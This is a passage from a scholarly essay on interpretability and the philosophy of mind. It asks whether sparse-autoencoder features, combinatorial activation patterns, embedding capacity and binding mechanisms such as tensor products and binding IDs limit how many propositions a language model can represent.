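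Absorption can make a unit look more precise than it is. Suppose a network has one feature for words that begin with S and another for the word "short". An accurate dictionary would represent "short" with both units. But a dictionary can reconstruct the activations equally well with a single "short" unit whose direction is the sum of both features, and this lowers the sparsity penalty because fewer units are active. The S unit then activates for other words that begin with S but not for "short". Chanin and colleagues found a case like this in one of Google's Gemma models. When they switched off the "short" unit, the model became much less likely to name the correct first letter, while switching off any other unit made little difference. Across many dictionaries, they estimated average absorption rates of up to about 35% on this spelling task.

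Training the same dictionary twice, with different random starting weights, can also produce different units, though the size of this effect varies. When Leask and colleagues did this with 3,072 units, 94% of the units in one dictionary had a similar direction in the other. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the units that reappear carry most of the useful information. The others mostly responded to uncommon surface patterns in the text, and although their individual directions changed, together they covered much the same region of activation space. The number of units is therefore a property of the dictionary, not of the space it divides.

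Even a convincing label is weak evidence that a unit matches a feature. Bolukbasi and colleagues showed people the sentences that most strongly activated various directions in BERT, a Google language model. People found a common pattern for 80% of the model's own units, 82% of random directions, and only 14% of random sets of sentences.

### The case for real features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that a definite list of features can exist despite these problems. They assume that every activation state is a sum of a few directions from a fixed list, and that the features occur in sufficiently varied combinations. They prove that describing the activations exactly with any shorter list must sometimes take at least twice as many directions for a single input. For instance, someone who always saw a tree beside a sidewalk might invent one word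 for both, but would then need an extra word to describe a tree standing alone.

Their theory predicts that small dictionaries should find the most common features, and that larger ones should keep these and add rarer ones. Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models, which turn texts into vectors so that a computer can compare them. About 70% of the directions in dictionaries of 4,096 units had a match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 units. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions. With a standard method that doesn't look for sparse features, the overlap was usually close to zero and never more than 15%.

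The theory also predicts that a general feature lost through splitting will come back in a large enough dictionary. Peng and colleagues found examples of this. A unit for words beginning with "a" became less accurate as dictionaries grew, then more accurate again at the largest sizes. The largest dictionary for one model had separate units for food, potatoes and hash browns.

This is the best evidence so far that dictionaries capture something that belongs to the network, but the number of features, if there is a definite one, is still unknown. Two directions counted as a match if their overlap was at least 0.7, so they could be as much as 45 degrees apart. Even by this standard, roughly 30% of the directions in the smaller dictionary did not persist. Peng and colleagues tested only embedding models, not models that write text, and new features were still appearing at the largest dictionary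 size.

### What dictionaries leave out

A dictionary never reconstructs activations perfectly, and researchers sometimes call the remainder "dark matter". The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the layer's activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. Engels and colleagues examined how the unexplained share falls as dictionaries for a Gemma model get larger. Their best-fitting curve levels off at about 19%, which suggests that roughly this share would remain unexplained even with an unlimited number of units. This figure is an extrapolation for one kind of tool and has not been proven to be a limit.

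The remainder also affects what networks do. In the 18-layer model that Ameisen and colleagues studied, 39% of the influence they traced from input to output passed through the part their 10 million units did not explain.

Some of the remainder may be features that don't fit the format. Engels and colleagues found that some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, with Monday next to both Sunday and Tuesday. In two larger models, transplanting only the plane containing the circle from one input to another reproduced most of the effect of transplanting the whole layer. Gurnee and colleagues found a curve that a model uses to track how many characters it has written.

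There is no obvious way to count such features. The circle could be one feature (the day of the week), two (the coordinates of a point in the plane) or seven (one for each day). Prieto and colleagues showed that a network can also produce a circle of months by compressing twelve separate but correlated features, so the shape alone doesn't show how many features there are. A sparse autoencoder tends to cover a curve with many units, each responding to a short stretch. Bhalla and colleagues found that dictionaries for a Llama model used far more units for such shapes than the shapes have dimensions. For a quantity that varies continuously, like the character count, the number of units could keep increasing without the network representing anything new.

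### The strong feature hypothesis

Few researchers doubt that networks represent many things as directions. The Golden Gate Bridge is one example, and He and colleagues could make Qwen models refuse requests by activating selected units. The strong feature hypothesis is the much bolder claim that a network can be completely described by listing such directions, each with a single meaning that people can understand, and how they affect one another. If this were true, a large enough dictionary would cover everything a network represents. Some AI safety proposals rely on something like this hypothesis, because they involve listing all of a model's features and checking that none is dangerous.

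The hypothesis combines two claims. The first is that the network represents everything as directions, and the curved features count against simple versions of this claim. The second is that each direction has a clear meaning of its own. The first claim could be true of a network without the second. Ordinary computer programs often have a variable that counts how many times a step has been repeated. Someone who knows the program can easily understand this variable, but someone who only looked at which inputs give it a high value might see no pattern. If a network has states like this, labelling units by the texts that activate them will miss their functional roles.

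Another objection is that a system can know something without having any state that explicitly represents it, which Dennett called tacit knowledge. A chess program might choose one move over another because it scored better in a search through millions of positions. The program has a state for its choice, but there may be no single state for the reason that the move is better. Similarly, if a system could apply a rule only by consulting an internal statement of it, it would need another rule for how to use that statement, and so on forever. It must therefore follow some rules because of how it is built, without consulting a statement of them.

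Defenders of the hypothesis can reply that much of what looks tacit may involve features nobody has found yet. The results of Peng and colleagues give them some support, at least for the claim that there are stable directions to find. But the objection from tacit knowledge doesn't depend on how good the dictionaries are, and a dispositionalist should expect even a perfect list of a network's features to omit some of its standing attitudes.

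The finite-dictionary argument doesn't require features to have meanings that people can understand. But even if the strong feature hypothesis were true, it wouldn't support the argument's second premise, because the hypothesis allows a network to represent a proposition by activating several features together.

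## How many states a network can tell apart

The second premise of the finite-dictionary argument is that only single features can play the functional roles that attitudes require. But networks usually activate several features at once, and in the running example about 100 of 34 million units are active at a time. If different sets of 100 could play different roles, the network would no longer be limited to one proposition per feature. Whether it escapes that limit depends on how many such sets there are and whether the rest of the network responds to them differently.

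### Counting the patterns

The number of ways to choose k active features from n is

n × (n − 1) × … × (n − k + 1) / (k × (k − 1) × … × 1)

For n = 34 million and k = 100, the numerator is the product of 100 numbers, each very close to 34 million, or about 2 to the power 25.02. That product is about 2 to the power 2,502. The denominator is about 2 to the power 525. Dividing gives about 2 to the power 1,977 patterns, or about 10 to the power 595.

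The exact figures matter little. If we count only the 12 million or so live units, the exponent falls to about 1,827. Ivanitskiy and colleagues count all patterns with at most k active features, but including the smaller patterns here adds only about one part in 340,000. A much smaller dictionary would also be enough, since pairs drawn from just 8,486 features make over 36 million patterns, more than the number of propositions in the gazetteer. A set of active features isn't yet a proposition, because it doesn't show which town is north of which, but the network has more than enough sets.

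It might still run out of activation states. If a layer holds 10,000 numbers and the computer stores each in 16 bits, the layer has 160,000 bits and so at most 2 to the power 160,000 states. Shi and colleagues give a more general bound for m numbers between −R and R, when the network can only distinguish values at least δ apart:

number of distinguishable states ≤ (1 + 2R/δ)ᵐ

Without a limit on precision, the number of states has no finite bound, because a single real number can take infinitely many values. In practice, noise may make most of the 16 bits per dimension useless, but even one usable bit in each would allow 2 to the power 10,000 states, far more than the number of patterns. The patterns would outnumber the 16-bit states only if about 12,400 features were active at once.

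Having enough states doesn't guarantee that each pattern gets its own. With the five directions in a plane, features 1 and 3 together produced the same state as a weaker feature 2. But two different patterns of k features produce different sums if every set of 2k directions is linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. Randomly chosen directions meet this condition if the layer has at least 2k dimensions, which is only 200 in the running example.

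### What a single later unit can do

Two internal states can differ without representing different contents. If later layers respond to both in the same way, the difference has no effect on the network's output.

The simplest response comes from one unit that takes a weighted sum of the layer's numbers and fires if the sum exceeds a threshold. In 1965, the information theorist Thomas Cover worked out how many ways such a unit can sort N points into "yes" and "no". For points in d dimensions with no special alignment (in a plane, no three on a line), the number is

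2 × [C(N − 1, 0) + C(N − 1, 1) + … + C(N − 1, d)]

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Four points in a plane have 2⁴ = 16 possible labellings, and the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14. If the points are the corners of a square, the two missing labellings are those that put diagonally opposite corners together, because no straight line separates one diagonal pair from the other.

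A unit can make every labelling of up to d + 1 points and exactly half the labellings of 2(d + 1) points. Beyond that, the proportion falls very quickly. With a million activation states in 10,000 dimensions, one unit can make about 2 to the power 80,800 of the 2 to the power 1,000,000 possible labellings. If someone labelled each state by tossing a coin, almost certainly no choice of weights could reproduce the labels.

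This means a single unit can't produce every pattern of responses, but attitudes don't require it to. For any two distinct states, some possible unit fires for one and not the other. Many units in several layers can also together make labellings that no single unit can. In the square example, two units could each detect one corner of a diagonal, and a third unit in the next layer could fire when either does.

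### Retrieving every set of documents

Research on search engines offers a harder test, in which one vector has to produce the right response from many units at once. Many search systems use an embedding model to turn each document and query into a vector, then return the documents whose vectors overlap most with the query's. Mathematically, the query's vector is like an activation state, and each document's vector is like the weights of one later unit. If every possible set of k documents has a query that retrieves it, then for every possible set of k later units, a layer of the same width can have a state that turns on only those units.

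Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, proved a lower limit on the number of dimensions this takes. Suppose that all vectors have length 1 and that each of the k right documents must outscore every wrong one by at least 2γ, where γ is the margin. Queries for different sets must then be at least 2γ apart, and only a limited number of points that far apart fit on a sphere. With n documents and d dimensions, it follows that

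d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

With a margin of 0.1, retrieving every set of 10 from a million documents takes at least 52 dimensions, and retrieving every set of 100 takes at least 425.

Weller and colleagues also tried to find suitable vectors by adjusting them directly, without any text. For pairs of documents, the largest number of documents the vectors could handle grew roughly with the cube of the dimension. Extrapolating the curve gave about 4 million documents for 1,024 dimensions and 250 million for 4,096.

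They then built a test called LIMIT from 50,000 short descriptions of people's likes and 1,000 questions about who likes a particular thing. Each question has two right answers, both drawn from the same group of 46 people, and the questions cover nearly every possible pair in that group. Leading embedding models struggled to place even 20% of the right answers among their top 100 results.

*Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the number of dimensions was not the main problem. It cites a 1985 result that 2k + 1 dimensions are enough to separate every set of k documents from the rest, however many documents there are, so pairs need only five dimensions. But the margin of separation can be tiny. With 50,000 documents in five dimensions, the construction guarantees a margin of only about 10⁻²⁰, which would be useless with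 16-bit numbers.

Bangachev and colleagues therefore asked how many dimensions give a good margin. The best possible margin in any number of dimensions is about 1/(2√k), and they proved that a width proportional to k log(n/k) is necessary and sufficient for a margin of that order. Sparse optimisation needs a width of the same order to recover k active features. Their result also rules out the margin of 0.1 in the earlier example with sets of 100, because the best possible margin for sets of that size is about 0.05.

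The training objective also matters. Bangachev and colleagues found that the sigmoid loss separated the sets in far fewer dimensions than the objective Weller and colleagues had used. The cubic curve therefore partly reflects how Weller and colleagues searched for vectors.

The results on LIMIT also suggest that the hard part is learning which vector to produce for a question. Weller and colleagues could fit the 46 documents that contain the answers into 12 dimensions by adjusting the vectors directly, but embedding models with thousands of dimensions failed even when searching only those 46. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model that read all 46 documents and 1,000 questions together, answered every question correctly. *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (2026) reports a similar gap on realistic benchmarks, where retrieval systems often do far worse than the geometry of their document vectors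 allows.

The positive result bears on the second premise. A transformer layer with 10,000 dimensions commonly feeds about 40,000 units in the next stage. There are about 2^1,004 ways to choose 100 of those units. Ignoring constant factors, about 600 dimensions are enough to give each choice its own state, which turns on those units with nearly the best possible margin. So a layer could have far more states with different effects than it has features, but this requires suitable weights, which training might not find.

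### The argument that w units distinguish only w atoms

Cochran (2025), in *On the Limits of Hierarchically Embedded Logic in Classical Neural Networks*, argues for a much lower limit, claiming that a one-layer network with w units "can only distinguish w atoms", or suitably sized linear combinations of atoms. An atom is a basic predicate that is true or false of the input. If this were right, it would support a conclusion close to that of the finite-dictionary argument, with units in place of features.

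Cochran's main premise is that such a layer can linearly combine at most w predicates. Cochran then considers the predicate "at least w + 1 distinct propositions follow from the input". Evaluating it seems to require w + 1 predicates, so the layer can't represent it, whatever the network's training. Cochran extends the argument to deeper networks with more complex predicates and larger counts.

The premise is false even for a layer with one unit. Suppose the unit has three on-off inputs, each with a weight of 1, and a threshold of 1.5. It fires exactly when at least two inputs are on, so a layer with w = 1 can detect that at least w + 1 propositions are true. The number of units in a layer doesn't limit how many inputs each unit can add up.

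The claim about atoms also fails once a layer can use distributed coding, which represents each thing by a pattern across several units. Two units can represent 100 states as evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1. A straight line can separate each state from the other 99, so a later unit can fire for that state alone. Each state's overlap with its own direction is only about 0.002 greater than its neighbours' overlap with that direction, but this difference is usable. This is consistent with Cover's theorem, because the later units need only 100 particular labellings, not all 2^100.

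Cochran's own construction makes the limit harder to defend. It describes a network's state with predicates such as "the third bit of unit 5's value is 1". With 16-bit values, w units already have 16w such predicates, which can be true or false in up to 2^(16w) combinations.

Two weaker claims are still true. First, w units can carry only w numbers that vary independently, so no linear readout can exactly recover more than w freely varying quantities. Superposition can represent more than w features because only a few are active at once. Second, a finite network, like any machine with finitely many states, cannot distinguish some sufficiently complex objects, although the number of states can grow exponentially with w.

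### Whether different prompts give different states

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, with probability 1, a standard transformer with randomly chosen starting weights gives every possible prompt a different activation state at its last token, and that ordinary training preserves this property.

The proof treats the distance between two prompts' states as a function of the weights. This function is smooth in a strong sense, which implies that it is zero either for all weights or only on a set of weights with zero volume, as a curve has zero area in a plane. One can construct weights that give the two prompts different states, so the distance isn't zero for all weights. Randomly chosen weights therefore have zero probability of giving the two prompts the same state.

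Nikolaou and colleagues then checked whether different prompts ever produced the same state in six trained models. They compared the states of 100,000 prompts, or about 5 billion pairs, and found no two the same. They counted two states as the same if they were within a millionth of each other, and the closest pair in the final layer of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B was 0.62 apart. For two models, they also took the ten prompts with the closest states and added every possible next token to each. This gave more than 343 billion further pairs per model, and none matched.

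They could also recover the text from the states. Their algorithm works through the text one position at a time, trying candidate tokens until one produces the observed state. It recovered all 100 test prompts, each 20 tokens long, from one layer of a small GPT-2 model, but it used the states at every position, not just the last.

The theorem assumes exact real numbers, but computers round them. A layer's state in Llama-3.1-8B consists of 4,096 numbers, so with 16 bits each there are at most 2^65,536 possible states. The model's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens allows about 17 bits of information per token, which means there are more possible prompts of 3,863 tokens than states. The model accepts prompts of up to about 128,000 tokens. Some prompts must therefore share a state, although nearly all the prompts in this calculation are gibberish.

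Coarser rounding produces collisions between ordinary texts as well. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) ran models on prompts drawn from a pool of 100,000 texts, then rounded the activations. There were no collisions at the original precision or at 8 bits. At 4 bits, 1,713 pairs collided in a version of Llama-3.1-8B, mostly in the deeper layers. Von Strauss also proved that states stay distinct if rounding moves each one by less than half the smallest distance between any two.

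These results establish that a network's states differ, but they are weak evidence that its thoughts differ. The theorem also holds for a network with random weights, which has learned nothing and presumably has no attitudes. It implies that "snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" produce different states, even though they express the same proposition. An interpretability researcher can recover the prompt from the state, but the model may use only part of that information. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) calls it an open question how the recoverable information relates to the directions a model uses for prediction.

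### How much text one vector can hold

Another line of research measures states by what they make a model do. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) placed one vector at the start of a language model's input. They kept the model's weights fixed and adjusted the vector until the model predicted a chosen text. With a single vector, Llama-3.1-8B could reproduce 1,568 tokens from books with more than 99% accuracy. For sequences of random words, the limit was 792 tokens.

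The difference arises because the model can already predict much ordinary text. To isolate the vector's contribution, Kuratov and colleagues calculated how many bits of uncertainty about the text the vector removed. These averages were much closer, at 4,866 bits for books and 4,541 for random words. The vector's 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each can hold 65,536 bits, so the model could use about 7% of that capacity. Both averages are more than twice the 1,977 bits needed to specify one of the patterns in the running example.

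*Progressive Cramming* (Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues, 2026) found a weakness in the 99% standard. Kuratov and colleagues had measured accuracy while showing the model the correct preceding tokens. When the model had to write the text by itself, the few remaining errors tended to come at the first or second token, and everything after them went wrong. Tarasov and colleagues lengthened the text one token at a time and stopped when the model could no longer reproduce it perfectly. By this stricter test, a single vector for Llama-3.1-8B held 1,438 tokens on average.

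This number depends on the layers that process the vector. When Tarasov and colleagues kept only the model's first layer and briefly retrained it, the limit fell to 97 tokens. It was 184 with two layers and 400 with four. The vector had the same number of dimensions each time, so dimensions and precision alone don't determine how many states a network can tell apart.

The vectors were also poor substitutes for the texts they reproduced. Tarasov and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on HellaSwag, a benchmark in which a model chooses the most plausible of four continuations. Its accuracy was 62% with the ordinary text alone, but fell to 41% when they kept the text and added a vector that encoded it. On another benchmark, where models had to write out their answers, similar vectors prevented them from giving any valid answers. Adding a random vector did little harm.

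So a state can have a very specific effect without having the broader role of a belief. A model that believed a text should be able to use it to answer questions, not just recite it. Counting these states could also overestimate the number of contents, because Tarasov and colleagues found that vectors that encode the same text equally well can be far apart and nearly perpendicular. But researchers had optimised the vectors in these experiments for recitation, so the results don't show that the states a model produces when it reads normally are equally hard to use.

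### What the weights can store

Activations carry occurrent attitudes, while dispositional ones depend on the weights. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained language models on biographies of invented people and calculated how much of the information the models learned (*Knowledge Capacity Scaling Laws*, 2024). The models stored about 2 bits per parameter when they saw each fact about 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit per parameter when they saw it 100 times. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters could store 16 billion bits.

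John Morris and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?*, trained models on random strings, which have no patterns to generalize from, and estimated that the models could memorize about 3.6 bits per parameter. Using 32 bits instead of 16 for each parameter raised the estimate only from 3.5 to 3.8, so most of the extra precision didn't help the models memorize.

Neither figure converts directly into a number of beliefs, because a limit on bits limits only independent information. If a network used a separate bit for each of the gazetteer's 35,994,000 propositions, it would need about 18 million parameters at 2 bits per parameter. But a list of the 6,000 towns from north to south settles every proposition of the form "A lies north of B". There are 6,000 × 5,999 × … × 1 possible lists, so specifying one takes about 67,000 bits, or roughly 33,000 parameters. The network would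 also need parameters for comparing two positions on the list, much as Cynthia needed a way to compare numbers.

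## How features are bound into propositions

Most texts involve many relations, and the same people and things fill different places in them. For example, "the doctor treats the nurse" and "the nurse treats the doctor" use the same three concepts. A network that represented each sentence only by activating those concepts would be in the same state for both. To distinguish them, it needs some form of binding that marks who fills which place in the relation.

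### Why a set of concepts is not a proposition

Addition ignores order, so if an activation state is a sum of feature directions, doctor + treats + nurse gives the same vector as nurse + treats + doctor. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a duck perched on a capybara and a capybara perched on a duck. *A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) investigates this bag-of-concepts problem for the concepts that a model can put into words.

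Suppose a network has 1,100 features, one for each of 1,000 entities and one for each of 100 relations in which order matters, such as treating. There are 1,000 × 999 = 999,000 ordered pairs of different entities, so the 100 relations yield 99.9 million propositions. Without binding, the network can only activate a relation together with two entities, which gives 49.95 million states. That is still far more than the number of features, but each state is ambiguous between two propositions.

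The ambiguity gets worse when a text makes several claims. Suppose the doctor treats the nurse and the nurse pays the clerk. If all three people take part and each relation holds once, the same five concepts fit 24 different pairs of claims, such as the clerk treating the nurse and the doctor paying the clerk.

One remedy would be a separate feature for each entity in each place, such as "doctor as the one treating". To represent one proposition at a time, the network would need only 2,000 entity features and 100 relation features. To represent several relations at once, it would need a feature for each entity in each place of each relation, or 200,000 in all. Even these would fail if one relation held twice, because "the doctor treats the nurse and the clerk treats the cook" would activate the same features as "the doctor treats the cook and the clerk treats the nurse".

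*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) argues that language models are unlikely to work this way, because they would have to learn an enormous vocabulary of features. The features would also have nothing in common, so a network that had learned about doctors treating people would have to learn separately about people treating doctors.

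Wattenberg and Viégas describe a more economical method. The network could represent the ordered pair (x, y) as Ax + By, where A and B are matrices, or fixed rules for turning one vector into another. Matrix A would change the direction representing whoever does the treating, and B the direction representing whoever receives it. With suitable matrices, the altered directions are nearly perpendicular, so later layers can read both. This method increases interference because the layer now carries twice as many directions.

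This method would also distort feature dictionaries. A sparse autoencoder trained on such a layer would probably find two directions for "doctor" and list them as separate units, which Wattenberg and Viégas call "echo features". The dictionary would then contain each concept twice, or three times if the relation had three places. Researchers don't yet know whether this happens in real networks.

### Tensor products

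Smolensky (1987) introduced a general method of binding called the tensor product representation. Smolensky explains in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990) that the method pairs each element of a structure with its place in that structure. Researchers now call the elements fillers and the places roles, and each filler and role has a vector. To bind a filler to a role, the method multiplies every number in the filler's vector by every number in the role's vector, which produces a grid. It then adds the grids together.

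In a toy example, let the doctor be (1, 2) and the nurse (3, 1). Let the treating role be (1, 1) and the patient role (1, −1). The verb is the same in both sentences, so the example leaves it out.

| | The doctor treats the nurse | The nurse treats the doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor's grid | rows (1, 1) and (2, 2) | rows (1, −1) and (2, −2) |
| Nurse's grid | rows (3, −3) and (1, −1) | rows (3, 3) and (1, 1) |
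| Sum | rows (4, −2) and (3, 1) | rows (4, 2) and (3, −1) |

Adding the doctor and nurse vectors gives (4, 3) for either sentence. This sum is the first column of both final grids, so that column records only who is involved. The second columns, (−2, 1) and (2, −1), are opposites and record who treats whom.

A single later layer can recover the fillers, because each is a weighted sum of the two columns. The average of the columns gives whoever does the treating, which is the doctor, (1, 2), in the first sentence and the nurse, (3, 1), in the second. Half the difference between the columns gives whoever is treated.

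To include the verb, the method needs a third role. Recovery is exact if the role vectors are linearly independent, so with three roles, each vector must contain at least three numbers. The network with 1,100 features would need only three role vectors to distinguish all 99.9 million propositions. If there are more roles than numbers in each role vector, the fillers start to interfere, but Smolensky notes that the method "saturates gracefully" as structures get larger.

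Language models' activations may have a tensor-product structure even though nobody designed them to. McCoy and colleagues first tested this on small networks that copied, reversed or interleaved lists of up to six letters. They fitted a tensor-product formula to the vectors each network used to encode its lists, then gave the formula's output to the rest of the network in place of those vectors. When the formula assigned each letter a role based on its position counted from both ends of the list, the networks' average accuracy was at least 97% on every task. A formula that gave every letter the same role did badly, except with networks trained to put letters in alphabetical order. The original order is irrelevant to that task, so these small networks seem to bind letters to roles only when the task requires it.

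McCoy and colleagues then examined seven language models, including Gemma-3-27b and Llama-3.1-8b. They looked at the activations for the final period in sentences such as "The spy helped the poet". A separate network could reconstruct every sentence perfectly, including who helped whom, from the formula's version of these activations. Because the researchers had trained that network for this purpose, the result shows that the period's activations contain bound information, but not that the language model uses it.

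McCoy and colleagues addressed this gap by replacing GPT-OSS-20b's representations of the input, at every layer, with the formula's output. The model's behavior remained largely the same on tasks in arithmetic, logic, computer code and grammar. They also edited a representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" by moving "clever" from the subject to the object, and the model then behaved as if the lawyer were clever.

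In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) fitted the formula to simple sentences with a subject, a verb and an object. It explained over 90% of the variance in each of three embedding models, but not far above 60% in some language models. For sentences with more varied grammar, McCoy and colleagues found that roles based on word position fitted much better than roles based on syntax. The period therefore seems to record mainly word order, and something else must determine what that order means.

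### Binding IDs

A transformer has a separate activation vector for every token, so it could leave the parts of a proposition at separate tokens and tag the ones that belong together. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found tags of this kind, which they call binding IDs.

The main task in "How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?" uses short texts in which, for example, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. According to the paper, the model adds one tag vector to its activations for Alice and a matching one to its activations for France, and marks Bob and Thailand with another pair. When a question asks where Bob lives, the model retrieves the country whose tag matches Bob's and answers "Bangkok".

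To test this, Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the two countries' tags by averaging over 500 samples. They added this difference to the activations for France and subtracted it from those for Thailand, which should exchange the tags. Before the exchange, a LLaMA model with 30 billion parameters answered at least 99% of questions correctly. Afterward, at most 3% of its answers matched the original text, because it now put Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. Exchanging the people's tags as well restored accuracy to at least 97%. Using random vectors of the same size instead had almost no effect.

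The tags are fairly general. In a test with three pairs, tags taken from a task about colored shapes gave 71% accuracy on the capitals task, compared with 88% for tags from the capitals task itself and 33% for guessing. Feng and Steinhardt found binding IDs in every sufficiently large LLaMA and Pythia model they examined, though they found a different mechanism in one question-answering task.

This method needs very few extra features. The number of tags depends on how many pairs the model must keep apart at once, and the same tags work for any people and countries. However, the tags are hard to label, because a unit for "second pair" would respond to Bob, to Thailand and, in another text, to a blue circle. Wattenberg and Viégas suggest that searches for meaningful directions could therefore miss relational information.

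Feng and Steinhardt tested only two or three pairs at a time, but their results suggest one limit on the number of pairs, because the model can distinguish tags only if they are far enough apart. When they moved one tag close to another, the model's accuracy on two pairs fell to about 50%, no better than guessing.

The capitals task also tests only part of binding. The model has to match each person with a country, but it doesn't have to mark their roles, because only the person can live in the country. The doctor and the nurse, however, could each treat the other. If they merely shared a tag, the model would represent that one treats the other but not which one, so it would also have to mark their roles.

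### Three signals for finding an answer

Later studies described the tags as positional, meaning they record whether a pair came first, second or third in the text. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) found in *Mixing Mechanisms* that the positional signal is only one of three and becomes unreliable in long lists.

They separated the signals by running a model on two texts. In the original, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the other, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. The researchers took the activations at the last token of the second text, just before the model retrieves its answer, and copied them into the run on the original text. Each signal predicts a different result:

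| Signal | What the copied activations point to | Answer from the original text |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second person in the list | Jam |
| Lexical | Ann | Ale |
| Reflexive | Pie | Pie |
| None of these | Nothing new | Tea |

A model needs the reflexive signal, a direct pointer to the answer itself, because information in these transformers flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. In "Tim loves tea", the activations for "Tim" can't include anything about tea, which comes later. If the question is "Who loves tea?", the model can't search for a name marked with tea, so it needs some other way to point to Tim.

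Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested nine Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They analyzed a small Gemma model in detail, using lists of 20 groups that each linked three items instead of two. The positional signal determined the answer near the beginning and end of the list, but explained only about 20% of the model's behavior in the middle. The lexical and reflexive signals partly made up for the weaker positional signal there. Many of the answers there that none of the signals predicted came from nearby groups. A formula that combined all three signals had 95% agreement with the model's next-token probabilities.

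The model's use of a single fact, such as that Tim loves tea, can depend on several signals whose relative importance changes with the fact's position in the list. A search for one state that plays the role of this belief might therefore fail, even though the model reliably answers questions about what Tim loves.

### Slots and cells

With the tags described so far, each token carries one binding. Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, asked whether a token can carry information about two entities at once. They ran Qwen3-32B on 10,000 prompts, each describing eight fictional characters with four sentences per character. Every description implied one of 15 traits, such as patience or bravery. They then trained classifiers to read, from the activations at the end of each sentence, the traits of all the characters mentioned so far.

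The classifiers found two main "slots", one for the trait of the character the text is currently describing and one for the trait of the previous character. The slots use different directions, so "this character is brave" and "the previous character was brave" have distinct representations even on the same token.

The model uses the previous-character slot to determine who came after Alice in a list, or whether two neighboring characters have opposite traits. To answer whether anyone in the story is tall, or what the tall person's name is, it instead reads the current-character slot at the tokens that describe the tall character. The previous-character slot also contains the answer, but the model doesn't use it for these questions. On a functionalist view, information in that slot has only part of the role that a belief about the character would have.

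Some sentences seem to require one token to carry two bindings. One of Bogdan and Lindsey's examples is "Alice prepares, and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares, and Alice consumes drinks." A model that reads "food" has to connect it with both Alice's preparing and Bob's consuming. Most of the models they tested, including GPT-4o and the much larger Qwen3-235B, struggled to say what Bob prepares. The newer Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro could do it. Bogdan and Lindsey suggest that these two models may have learned to bind better, either by using the previous-character slot more or by getting around its limits in some other way.

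In longer texts, each entity may have several relations. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2026) examines passages such as one where Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose comes from Austin and lives in Berlin. It reports that Llama3-8B and Qwen3-8B arrange these places in something like a grid. One direction in activation space encodes which person a place belongs to, by order of mention, and another encodes the relation. Berlin is in the cell for the second person and the second relation.

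Dai and colleagues moved activations within this grid and confirmed that the models use it. The model was most likely to answer "Berlin" when they kept Berlin's activation within its own cell, and less likely the further they moved it away. Shifting the relation by one step made the next relation's answer more likely. Large disturbances along the grid greatly reduced accuracy, but similar disturbances in random directions had little effect.

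The grid needs only a few dimensions for all its cells. It marks each cell with two numbers, one for the person and one for the relation, and the model can reuse the cells for any text. As with binding IDs, though, the grid can only hold as many cells as the model can tell apart.

### How many bindings a model can keep at once

Small open models often lose track of which task belongs to which entity after only a few assignments. Ravulapalli and Chadha's *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (2026) tested this by giving models lists that assigned a different task to each of several entities, then asking about one entity. A model's threshold was the smallest number of assignments at which its accuracy fell below the midpoint between its single-assignment score and chance. Across 29 models with up to 12 billion parameters, thresholds ranged from 3 to 24, the highest value the test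 could measure.

Model size alone didn't determine the threshold. It stayed between 3 and 6 in Pythia models from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. In the Qwen2.5 family, it rose from 3 in the smallest model to at least 24 in the 3-billion-parameter model, then fell to 16 in the 7-billion-parameter model. The median was 3 for models trained with older methods and 16 for those trained with newer methods. All of these models are small by current standards, so their thresholds are a poor guide to those of the leading models.

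Irrelevant text could also greatly reduce accuracy. With eight assignments, the eight models in one comparison answered between 27% and 96% of questions correctly. After 256 tokens of unrelated text, none answered more than 31% correctly.

These failures could mean that the model never stored the binding, or that it stored the binding but failed to retrieve it. Ravulapalli and Chadha show that accuracy alone can't distinguish the two. They also found that in seven models, an assignment's place in the list helped to predict errors, while the overlap between the entities' vectors added almost nothing to the prediction. This fits the finding that positional signals blur in long lists, and it counts against the simple explanation that the entities' vectors overlap too much.

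A low threshold limits only how many propositions a model can represent at once. A model that could hold only one binding at a time could still represent any of the 99.9 million propositions. A model that could hold three could represent about 1.7 × 10²³ different sets of three.

### Bindings made at question time

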